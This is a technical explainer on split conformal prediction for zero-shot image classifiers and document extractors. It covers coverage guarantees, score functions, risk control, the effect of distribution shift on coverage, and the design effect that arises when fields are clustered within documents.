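# Conformal prediction for vision-language and document models when calibration and deployment data differ

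## Conformal prediction, exchangeability and the models in question

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s, and split conformal prediction, the variant most people use today, followed in 2002. The method treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about how good it is or what distribution the data follow, but the prediction sets are large when the model is bad.

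Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of data points as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every permutation of the order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a finite pile, because every order is equally likely even though the draws depend on one another. If an engineer shuffles 2,000 labelled invoices and splits the stack in two, the two halves are exchangeable. Next month's invoices were not part of that shuffle. They may come from different suppliers or a different scanner, and no calculation on the old invoices can make the new ones exchangeable with them.

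### Zero-shot classifiers and document extractors

A zero-shot classifier is a vision-language model that labels an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, without training on the task. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and phrases to vectors of length one in a shared space. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, set out how a classifier comes of this. The user writes one or more prompts for each class ("a photo of a lynx") and averages their text vectors into a prototype tⱼ for class j. For an image x with vector v, the probability of class y is then

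p(y | x) = exp(v·t_y / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / τ),

where v·t is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all classes, and τ is a temperature that CLIP learned in pre-training. These numbers add up to one, but nothing in the formula makes a class with p = 0.8 correct 80 percent of the time. They also depend on the wording of the prompts, since new wording moves the prototypes.

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration data (labelled examples kept out of training, which set the threshold) to be exchangeable with the deployment data (the inputs on which the calibrated system runs). Neither has to resemble CLIP's pre-training data, which differ from almost any task a user brings to the model. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues note that this mismatch leaves coverage intact but may reduce efficiency, meaning larger prediction sets.

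A document extractor reads a page and returns named fields, such as invoice number, date, supplier and total. Some extractors tag the words found by text recognition, using their positions as well as their content. Others are vision-language models that take the page image and write the answer out as text. Most attach a confidence to each value, or let the user compute one from the probabilities of the words in it. Fields with a short list of possible values, such as currency, can be treated like image classes. A total or an invoice number has no such list, so people who run extractors more often decide only whether a value can go straight into the accounts or a person should check it. Many pages also share a template, meaning a recurring design such as one supplier's invoice form, and the extractor tends to succeed or fail on a template as a whole.

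### Split conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction starts from a trained model and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the input x according to the model. For a classifier, the simplest score is one minus the probability the model gives to y. The user chooses the error level α, which is the permitted rate of misses.

1. Fix the score function before looking at the calibration data.
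2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples, which gives S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Set k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, return every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Step 1 is easy to violate by accident. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who has two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though all the data are exchangeable. Fitting a small classifier on top of CLIP with the calibration labels causes a similar problem, because the model then fits those examples better than it will fit new ones.

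The formula for k uses n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new input along with the n calibration examples. This makes the threshold slightly stricter. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, k is 90, so nine of the 99 calibration examples score above the threshold, a miss rate of 9.1 percent rather than 10. When n is very small, k exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every candidate. At α = 0.10 this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

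### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α uses the score of the new input paired with its true answer, written Sₙ₊₁, which is not yet known. It also assumes that no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, by the definition of the set.
2. This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If k or more calibration scores lie below it, it exceeds q and its rank is k + 1 or higher; if fewer than k do, it is below q and its rank is at most k.
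3. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold each of the ranks 1, …, n + 1. This is the line that uses exchangeability.
4. Coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), coverage is at least 1 − α, and since rounding up adds less than one to k, coverage stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when they occur. Line 3 is about the scores, but the assumption is about the data. A lemma in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that exchangeable data give exchangeable scores, because the same fixed function produces all of them. If an operator calibrates with one prompt and deploys with another, the scores come from two different functions, and line 3 can fail even though the images are exchangeable.

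Lines 1, 2 and 4 hold for any numbers. When deployment inputs tend to score higher than calibration inputs, Sₙ₊₁ takes the top ranks more often than it would under exchangeability, and coverage drops below k/(n + 1) by an amount that depends on how far the scores have shifted. When deployment inputs tend to score lower, coverage rises and the sets are larger than necessary.

For n = 99 and α = 0.10, the bounds put expected coverage between 0.90 and 0.91, and it is exactly 0.90 if the scores have no ties. This expectation averages over both the new input and the draw of the calibration set. A company that uses a single calibration set has a fixed long-run coverage, which may be above or below 0.90. If the data are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets,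 with mean 0.90 and standard deviation √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 0.03. A little under half of all calibration sets of this size give long-run coverage below 0.90, and a value of 0.86 does not prove that anything has shifted.

The spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) offer 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb because that many typically keep coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. A user who wants more assurance can run the procedure at an error level slightly below α, chosen so that at most, say, one calibration set in ten leads to coverage below 1 − α.

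### Three scores for classification

The guarantee holds for any score function, even random noise, but the score determines whether the sets are useful. Most work on image classifiers uses one of three scores. To define them, let p(y | x) be the model's probability of class y, let p₁(x) ≥ p₂(x) ≥ … be the class probabilities sorted from highest to lowest, and let r be the rank of class y in that order.

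LAC (least ambiguous classifier) looks only at the class in question:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities from the top of the list down to and including y:

s(x, y) = p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pᵣ(x).

RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for classes far down the list:

s(x, y) = p₁(x) + … + pᵣ(x) + λ · max(0, r − r₀),

where the user chooses the penalty λ ≥ 0 and the rank r₀ after which it starts. Both APS and RAPS have versions with a random term that breaks ties, which people often leave out in practice. Here is how the formulas treat one image with five classes, taking λ = 0.05 and r₀ = 1:

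| Class | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lynx | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Fox | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Hare | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The columns are not comparable because each score gets its own threshold from the calibration data. If the LAC threshold were 0.80, the prediction set for this image would be tabby cat and lynx.

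LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. APS spreads coverage more evenly. It is modeled on what a user would do with perfect probabilities, which is to add classes from most to least likely until their total passes 1 − α. APS produces large sets on difficult images because a model with a thousand classes leaves a little probability on hundreds of them, and small differences among those probabilities determine how many classes the set includes. The RAPS penalty is meant to keep these unlikely classes out. APS can also produce an empty set when a very confident model gives the top class a probability above the threshold, though implementations usually return that class anyway.

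### Coverage on average, by group and for each input

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs and can hide large differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with two groups, one making up 90 percent and the other 10, where the sets always cover the first group and never the second. Marginal coverage is still 0.90, as guaranteed. An invoice system could likewise have perfect coverage on the templates of its regular suppliers and none on the rest.

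Group-conditional coverage means coverage of at least 1 − α within each named group, such as a field type or template family. To achieve it, the user sorts the calibration data by group and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies to each group, because exchangeable data remain exchangeable within a group. Each threshold is based on fewer examples, however, so each group's actual coverage varies more. If the groups are the true labels, the result is class-conditional coverage. The label of a new input is unknown, so the procedure tests each candidate class against the threshold computed from that class's calibration examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a class with fewer than roughly 1/α calibration examples has an infinite threshold and therefore appears in every prediction set.

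The strongest requirement is full conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 1 − α at every input x. No method can usefully achieve this for every possible distribution when inputs never repeat exactly, as is practically the case for photographs and scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a procedure does achieve it, and pick any distribution P, input x and answer y. Now contaminate P so that, with a tiny probability ε, a draw returns the pair (x, y) instead of a draw from P. The true answer at x is always y under the contaminated distribution, so the procedure must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α. But the chance that any of the n calibration examples is contaminated is at most nε; otherwise they are all ordinary draws from P. Letting ε go to zero shows that the procedure must also include y at x with probability at least 1 − α under P. Since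 y was arbitrary, this holds for every answer at every input. A procedure that ignored the data and returned every possible answer with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, would do as well.

Weakening the requirement slightly does not help much. Suppose the user only wants coverage of 1 − α in every region of inputs that holds at least a share d of the data, without specifying the regions beforehand. Ordinary conformal prediction at level 1 − αd achieves this, because even if all the misses fell into one region, they would be few enough. For α = 0.10 and d = 0.05, this means 99.5 percent marginal coverage, which requires very large sets and at least 199 calibration examples before the sets can exclude any answer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show, for numerical answers, that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. Coverage for groups fixed in advance, each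 with enough data, is about the strongest distribution-free guarantee that is still useful.

### Accepting an answer or sending it to review

Document systems usually act on one value at a time. The extractor proposes a value with a confidence, and a rule accepts it if the confidence is at least λ and sends it to a person otherwise. Two numbers describe such a rule. The acceptance rate is the share of values that pass without human review. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones:

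R(λ) = P(value is wrong | confidence ≥ λ).

Ordinary prediction sets do not control selective risk. A natural rule is to accept a value whenever it is the only one in its prediction set. A 90 percent guarantee allows an average of 100 misses in 1,000 inputs. If 400 of those inputs get single-value sets, all 100 misses may be among them, in which case a quarter of the accepted values would be wrong even though coverage is still 90 percent.

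Conformal risk control can handle other kinds of error. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which replaces the miss with a general loss and picks the setting λ so that the expected loss on a new input is at most a chosen β. The loss must be monotone, meaning that it never rises as λ becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1, the method takes the least cautious λ whose average loss on the calibration data is at most β − (1 − β)/n. If the loss is the plain miss, this is the same as split conformal prediction and again allows nine misses in 99.

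For a review rule, the loss can be set to 1 if a value is both accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the cut-off never increases this loss. Conformal risk control then bounds the share of all values that are accepted and wrong, which is weaker than bounding selective risk, the error rate among accepted values. If that share is 2 percent and the acceptance rate is 40 percent, selective risk is 5 percent. Selective risk is not monotone, because a higher cut-off may remove mostly correct values and raise the error rate among the rest. The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets, with the same spread around that average as coverage has.

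*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the monotonicity condition and gives a stronger guarantee, P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the risk of the chosen setting is at most α. The procedure treats the choice of λ as a series of hypothesis tests. For each λ on a grid, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α. The calibration data give a p-value for each hypothesis, and a correction for multiple testing limits the probability of any false rejection to δ. Every λ whose null hypothesis is rejected is safe to use, and the user may pick the one with the highest acceptance rate using the same data.

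For selective risk, the p-value can be a binomial tail probability if the calibration values are independent. Suppose a cut-off accepts 200 calibration values, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. If the true selective risk were 5 percent, the probability of five or fewer errors would be 0.06, and of six or fewer, 0.12. The cut-off therefore passes with five errors but fails with six, although six in 200 is an observed error rate of only 3 percent. This applies to a single test, or to a sequence of cut-offs tested in an order fixed beforehand, stopping at the first failure. With a Bonferroni correction over a grid of 20 cut-offs, each test has to meet the level 0.10/20, and the same 200 values may contain no more than two errors. A very strict cut-off may accept too few values to pass, since even with no errors it needs at least 45 to rule out a 5 percent risk at level 0.10. If no cut-off passes,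 the procedure returns none.

The extra certainty does not protect against differences between calibration and deployment data. Conformal risk control needs exchangeable data, as split conformal prediction does, and Learn-then-Test needs independent draws from one distribution. The δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, but not for a shift in the data, such as one caused by a change of supplier.

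### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y factors as P(x)·P(y | x) or as P(y)·P(x | y). Shifts are usually named for the factor that changes between calibration and deployment.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a classifier calibrated on photographs of animals may be applied to pencil sketches of the same animals, but the correct label for a sketch of a lynx is still "lynx". Similarly, a document model may receive forms from a new supplier that prints the total at the top right instead of at the bottom. The correct answer for any given page has not changed, but such pages were rare in the calibration data. If the user knows how much more common each kind of input has become, weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee through a weighted form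 of exchangeability.

Under label shift, by contrast, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In winter a larger share of a hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia, but an X-ray with pneumonia looks the same in January as in July. When a company expands abroad, its accounts department receives more invoices in euros and fewer in dollars, but the invoices in each currency keep their appearance. Marginal coverage can change simply because the mix of answers does. If the prediction sets cover dollar invoices more reliably than euro invoices, a larger share of euro invoices lowers marginal coverage.

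In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, an online shop may relabel photographs of ankle boots from "shoes" to "boots", or a finance team may redefine the field "total" as the amount before tax. In the second case, the pages look the same, but an extractor that used to return the right number now returns the wrong one with the same confidence.

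Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. A new supplier may use a new layout, a different currency and a different definition of the invoice date. The distinction still matters because some kinds of shift are easier to detect without labels. An operator can see a new layout in the pages, and a changed mix of currencies usually shows up in the model's outputs, for example as more amounts in euros. A redefined field can leave both pages and outputs unchanged, in which case an operator can detect it only by checking the answers.

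## How a shift in the data becomes lost coverage

Covariate, label and concept shift all affect coverage by changing the distribution of the nonconformity scores. For this reason Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, work with the scores directly, whatever happened to the data behind them. Once an operator has calibrated a system, the threshold q is a fixed number, so coverage after a shift is

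F₁(q) = P(S ≤ q),

where S is the score of a deployment input paired with its true answer, and F₁ is the cumulative distribution function of such scores. If F₀ is the same function for the calibration distribution, coverage before the shift was F₀(q), or about 1 − α. The shift costs F₀(q) − F₁(q), which is the vertical gap between two curves at a single point. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, take the absolute value of this difference as the coverage gap, so that excess coverage counts as a fault too.

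How much the data visibly changes is a poor guide to how much coverage is lost. If a supplier starts printing its invoices on yellow paper and the extractor reads them as easily as before, the scores and the coverage don't change. If an update to the text-recognition software sometimes turns a 3 into an 8, the page images are the same and the misread amounts look ordinary, but the scores of the true amounts go up. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) describe a harmless case in linear regression where the inputs form a time series and are far from exchangeable. The prediction errors are still nearly exchangeable if the number of data points is much larger than the square of the number of input variables and the inputs are not too strongly correlated.

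### A worked example

Suppose the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, with enough of them that sampling error is negligible. For 90 percent coverage, the threshold is q = 1.28. A new scanner then raises every deployment score by 0.5. A score now stays at or below 1.28 only if it would have been at or below 0.78 with the old scanner, which has a probability that is coincidentally also about 0.78. Coverage therefore falls from 90 percent to about 78 percent, and misses rise from 10 in 100 to about 22.

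The same rise of 0.5 has different effects at other coverage targets:

| Target coverage | Threshold | Coverage after the shift | Loss | Misses multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.4 |

At strict targets, the coverage loss is small in percentage points because few scores lie near the threshold. But a user who chose 99 percent coverage, presumably because misses have serious consequences, now gets more than three times as many misses as the target allows.

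The average score alone does not determine coverage either. If it stays at zero while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, coverage at the threshold of 1.28 drops to 0.80. If instead every score falls by 0.5, coverage rises to 0.96, and a threshold of 0.78 would have been enough.

Coverage can rise when a model performs worse. For example, a classifier with two classes might have a LAC threshold of 0.6, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. On sharp photographs, the model gives one class 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the set contains one class. On blurred photographs, it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so the set contains both. Coverage is then 100 percent, but the sets are useless because they don't narrow down the answer. If the model had stayed confident on the blurred photographs and picked the wrong class more often, coverage would have fallen. The direction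 depends on whether the model's confidence drops along with its accuracy, and Barber and colleagues note that nobody can predict it without further assumptions.

### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The score is at most q" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance d between the calibration and deployment score distributions. This gives

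coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − d.

In the example, d is about 0.20, so the bound guarantees coverage of only 0.70, while actual coverage is 0.78. The bound is loose because it must hold even for the worst possible threshold. For two normal curves half a unit apart, that threshold is 0.25, the midpoint between their centres. It corresponds to 60 percent coverage, and in that row of the table the loss equals d. At a target of 0.99, the bound guarantees 0.79 and actual coverage is 0.97.

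This simple bound compares one calibration distribution with one deployment distribution. Barber and colleagues prove a more general one, which allows every data point to have its own distribution and the points to depend on one another. It also lets the user give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Let uᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1). The weighted method gives the i-th calibration score the share uᵢ, places the remaining share at infinity, and takes as its threshold the smallest value at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Write R for the list of all n + 1 scores, the new input's included, and Rⁱ for the list after the i-th calibration example and the new input have changed places. Then

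coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ uᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ),

where d(R, Rⁱ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. If the data are exchangeable, changing places makes no difference, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. Using fixed weights therefore costs no guaranteed coverage when there was no shift after all.

The proof is short and, like the rank argument for exchangeable data, asks how often the new score can be extreme.

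1. Call a position in a list extreme if its score exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole list. Extreme positions can hold a total share of at most α, whatever the numbers are.
2. Draw a position at random, with probability equal to its share, and let the new input change places with the example there. If the prediction set misses the true answer, the new score is extreme in its new position. This step needs the new input to have at least as large a share as any calibration example, which is why no weight may exceed 1.
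3. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum, over all positions i, of uᵢ times the probability that position i is extreme in Rⁱ.
4. Replacing Rⁱ by R changes each of these probabilities by at most d(R, Rⁱ). What remains is the expected share of the extreme positions in R, which by step 1 is at most α.

When the data distribution changes once, between calibration and deployment, the general bound is weaker than the simple one. In the normal example, the distance between the original and the swapped list is about 0.28, so the general bound guarantees coverage of 0.62, compared with 0.70 from the simple bound. Barber and colleagues also give a version for independent data that needs only the distance d between single data points and replaces d(R, Rⁱ) with 2d − d². It guarantees 0.54 for the scores in the example.

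When the irregularities also run through the calibration data, the general bound is better than one based on the distance to an exchangeable sequence. Barber and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no answers whose probability of "yes" alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. Over a long sequence the pattern is easy to detect, so the distance to any exchangeable sequence is close to 1 and a bound that uses it gives no useful guarantee. But swapping two data points barely changes the distribution, so the general bound limits the loss of coverage to 4ε.

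Weights help when older examples are less like the new input. A common choice is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each step back in time. If the distribution changed abruptly k examples ago and has been stable since, the coverage loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is close to 1 just after the change, which makes it uninformative, but it falls to 0.37 after 100 new labelled examples and 0.05 after 300. If the distribution instead drifts by at most ε per example, in total variation distance, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), or 0.02 for ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which at ρ = 0.99 is about 200 calibration examples, however long the archive. Setting all weights to zero would reduce the bound on the loss to zero, but every prediction set would then contain every answer.

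Barber and colleagues tried this on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting transfers between two states with a target coverage of 0.90. Conformal prediction without weights reached 0.852. Weighting with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 0.890 and made the intervals about 7 percent wider. When they shuffled the same records at random, which makes them exchangeable, the unweighted method reached 0.899, so the shortfall came from the order of the data.

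### Why the distance is rarely known

To compute either bound, an operator needs the scores of the true answers in deployment, which require labels. With enough new labels to estimate the whole score distribution, the operator could instead count the misses directly or set a new threshold.

Unlabelled inputs are easier to obtain, but the distance between their calibration and deployment distributions is usually unhelpful. If all the calibration pages use one supplier's template and all the deployment pages use another's, the two sets do not overlap. Their distance is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing even if the extractor handles both templates perfectly. Barber and colleagues stress that the distance between scores can be far smaller than the distance between raw data, because a score reduces each data point to one number. Under concept shift, the distance between inputs can instead understate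 the change in scores, and may be zero even when the scores change.

The total variation distance is also impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities, according to Correia and Louizos. Two finite samples of a continuous score have no values in common, so the total variation distance between their empirical distributions is always 1, even when both samples come from the same distribution.

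Xu and colleagues object that total variation ignores where the two score distributions differ, while coverage depends on one threshold. They prefer the Wasserstein distance W, the area between the two cumulative curves, and bound the coverage gap by √(2LW), where L is the highest value of the calibration score density. W can be estimated from samples and split into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. This makes it a better quantity to reduce while training a model, though it does not necessarily give a better guarantee. In the normal example, W is 0.5 and L is about 0.40, so the bound on the gap is 0.63 and the guaranteed coverage is only 0.27.

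In practice the distance has to come from outside knowledge. Barber and colleagues think qualitative knowledge is often enough. For example, if the data are known to drift slowly, decaying weights should keep the loss of coverage low. An operator can also assume a maximum distance and widen the threshold accordingly, as *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) does for a family of distances that includes total variation. Barber and colleagues say no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions when the deployment distribution bears no resemblance to the calibration data.

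### Shifts in one input or in the relation between inputs

A document model may take as input a page image, the recognised text, the position of each word's box and a prompt, and its score depends on all of them together. A new text-recognition engine changes the text and boxes but not the images or the prompt. How much the scores change depends on how heavily the model relies on the text and boxes.

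The clearest measurements come from experiments that remove one input altogether. In *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, Azizi (2026) trained models to predict a number from tabular data combined with text, images or both. He set the threshold on complete inputs with a coverage target of 0.95, then replaced the text or image vector with zeros. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) ran a similar test on classifiers with a coverage target of 0.90. The classifiers recognised digits from an image and a sound recording (AVMNIST), or judged sentiment (CMU-MOSEI) and humour (UR-FUNNY) from text, sound and video.

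| Study | Data | Missing input | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi | IMDB-WIKI portraits | Text | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| Azizi | IMDB-WIKI portraits | Image | 0.95 | 0.759 |
| Azizi | Swiss apartment listings | Text | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Azizi | Swiss apartment listings | Image | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Azizi | Swiss apartment listings | Text and image | 0.95 | 0.790 |
| Moayedikia | AVMNIST | Image or sound | 0.90 | 0.667 |
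| Moayedikia | CMU-MOSEI | One or two of three | 0.90 | 0.943 |
| Moayedikia | UR-FUNNY | One or two of three | 0.90 | 0.951 |

The portraits show how uneven the effect can be within one system. To keep 95 percent coverage, the intervals needed to be 123 percent wider without the image but only 0.6 percent wider without the text, so the model had hardly used the text.

Moayedikia appears to have set the single threshold in his comparison on complete inputs, although he describes it as an average over complete and incomplete ones. On AVMNIST, coverage was 0.893 for complete inputs but 0.742 overall. A threshold calibrated on the same mixture as the test data would give about 0.90 overall.

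On CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY, losing an input raised coverage, probably because the model became less sure and more classes passed the threshold, as in the two-class example above. The prediction sets averaged 1.83 labels on UR-FUNNY, which has only two labels. On AVMNIST, which has ten classes, they averaged 1.79, too few to make up for the missing image or sound.

None of these data sets contains business documents, and a missing input differs from a degraded one. A system can check for a blank vector, but a poor scan still yields text, some of it wrong, and the model may be as confident in that text as in text from a clean scan.

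The relation between inputs can also change while each input still looks familiar. Suppose a system straightens tilted scans before text recognition but passes the original image to the model. The image, words and box coordinates are each typical, but the boxes no longer lie over their words in the image.

Suppose a company's invoices are split evenly between European and American addresses, and also between decimal commas and decimal points. The extractor uses the address to decide whether "1.234" means a little over one or more than a thousand. In the calibration data, address and number format match on 90 percent of pages. The prediction sets contain the true total on 95 percent of the matching pages and 45 percent of the others, so overall coverage is 90 percent. Some suppliers then move to billing services that choose the format without regard to the address. The share of matching pages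 drops to 50 percent, and coverage falls to 70 percent. Both addresses and both formats are still as common as before, so an operator who tracks each of them separately misses this covariate shift, which shows up only in the combination of address and format.

Azizi offers some evidence that coverage is weakest when inputs conflict. He trained a separate predictor on each input and measured how much their predictions disagreed. In the third of cases with the most disagreement, coverage averaged 0.923 against a target of 0.95, even though calibration and test data came from the same distribution. If deployment had only such cases, coverage would fall short of the target by less than three percentage points. But these were ordinary disagreements that also occurred in the calibration data. Misplaced boxes or a broken link between address and number format could shift the scores much more.

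## Fields, documents and templates: what has to be exchangeable

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. In document extraction, fields on the same page share a scan, a layout and often the same recognition errors, so a blurred page or a template the extractor handles badly raises many of their scores together. Four thousand fields from a hundred documents are therefore not four thousand independent observations, even though each field has its own value, confidence and correct answer.

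Calibration fields from the same document are not exchangeable with a field from a new document, even if nothing about the documents has changed. For example, with two calibration fields from document A and a new field from document B, the scores from A tend to be close to each other, while the score from B may be far from both. Swapping the new field with the second field from A changes the joint distribution, because the first and third scores now tend to be close instead of the first and second.

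Counting fields instead of documents can push coverage below the target. As an extreme case, suppose 15 calibration documents have 100 fields each, and all the fields in a document have the same score. At α = 0.10, split conformal prediction uses the 1,351st smallest of the 1,500 field scores as its threshold, which is the 14th smallest of the 15 document scores. A new document's score is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks among the document scores, so expected coverage is 14/16, or 87.5 percent. Counting documents would make the threshold the 15th smallest score and raise expected coverage to 15/16, or 93.75 percent.

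### The design effect

Real documents lie between this extreme and full independence. Let p be the target coverage, m the number of fields per document, and ρ the correlation between two fields of the same document in whether they fall below the threshold. If the fields were independent, the number below the threshold in one document would have variance m·p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ·p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of fields, which multiplies the variance by

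D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor, D, is called the design effect in survey statistics. Dividing the number of fields by D gives the effective number of independent observations. For 800 documents with 17 fields each and ρ = 0.07, D is 1 + 16 × 0.07 = 2.12, so the 13,600 fields are equivalent to about 6,400 independent observations.

That loss hardly matters for a single threshold at 90 percent, where it raises the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets from 0.26 to 0.37 percentage points. With 50 such documents, the standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.5 points. Labelling more fields on the same pages helps only up to a limit, because the effective number of fields cannot exceed the number of documents divided by ρ. For 800 documents and ρ = 0.07, that limit is about 11,400.

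The correlation in this formula measures how strongly fields of the same document tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, not how strongly their scores are correlated. Noonan (2026) proves in a preprint, *The Exceedance Design Effect*, that the variance of coverage depends on this correlation for large samples. In his example, each document has two fields. In half of the documents both fields have the same score, and in the other half one score is as far above the middle of the range as the other is below it. The correlation between the scores is zero, but at a threshold for 90 percent coverage the correlation in the formula is 4/9 and the design effect is 1.44.

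The same thing happens with real scores. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions, grouped by source paragraph. Within paragraphs, the estimated correlation between scores was about zero, but after he applied a cut-off at the 90th percentile it was 0.064. In a collection of documents, about 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent rows for a threshold at the median and 621 for a threshold at the 95th percentile. The effective sample size therefore depends on the coverage target, and an operator who changes the target has to re-estimate the sample size.

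The design effect is larger when documents vary in length. In the formula, m becomes the sum of the squared document sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives long documents more weight. If half of the 800 documents had 5 fields and the other half 29, the average would still be 17, but m would be 25.5 and D would be 2.7. The 13,600 fields would then count as about 5,000 independent ones. This adjustment assumes that document length is unrelated to the scores, which is doubtful for invoices, since one with forty line items may be harder to read than one with two.

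The design effect describes how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Dividing the sample size by it does not restore the exact lower bound on expected coverage, because that bound requires exchangeable data.

### Four thousand tokens from a hundred receipts

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) applied split conformal prediction to document extraction, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point. They used WildReceipt, a public set of 1,739 photographed receipts with 1,192 templates, training on 1,167 receipts, calibrating on 100 and testing on 472. They fine-tuned ERNIE-Layout and three versions of LayoutLM, all of which combine the text, position and appearance of each word. The models assign each word one of 23 labels, such as "total, value", "total, keyword", or "other" for text of no interest.

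The nonconformity score was the model's raw output for the true label with its sign reversed. The 100 calibration receipts contained 4,074 tokens, and the error level was α = 0.02. With LayoutLMv2, the model analysed in detail, coverage on the test receipts was 98.3 percent. The prediction sets held 1.38 labels on average, and 70 percent held only one.

In the test set, 41.44 percent of receipts had at least one word whose true label was missing from its prediction set. This is compatible with high coverage per word because a receipt has about 40 words, and a miss on any of them counts. If misses were independent, about half of all receipts with 41 tokens would have at least one. The observed share is lower because misses cluster on difficult receipts and because receipts differ in length. Coverage per receipt had a standard deviation of 0.03, whereas independent misses would give about 0.02.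 This suggests a design effect of roughly 2, although the reported figure is rounded and the unequal lengths explain some of the difference. The 4,074 tokens would then carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

Coverage also differed between labels. It was 99.5 percent for product prices, but 93.1 percent for tip amounts and 90.6 percent for the word that announces a tip. The guarantee is only marginal, and tips are too rare to affect the average much.

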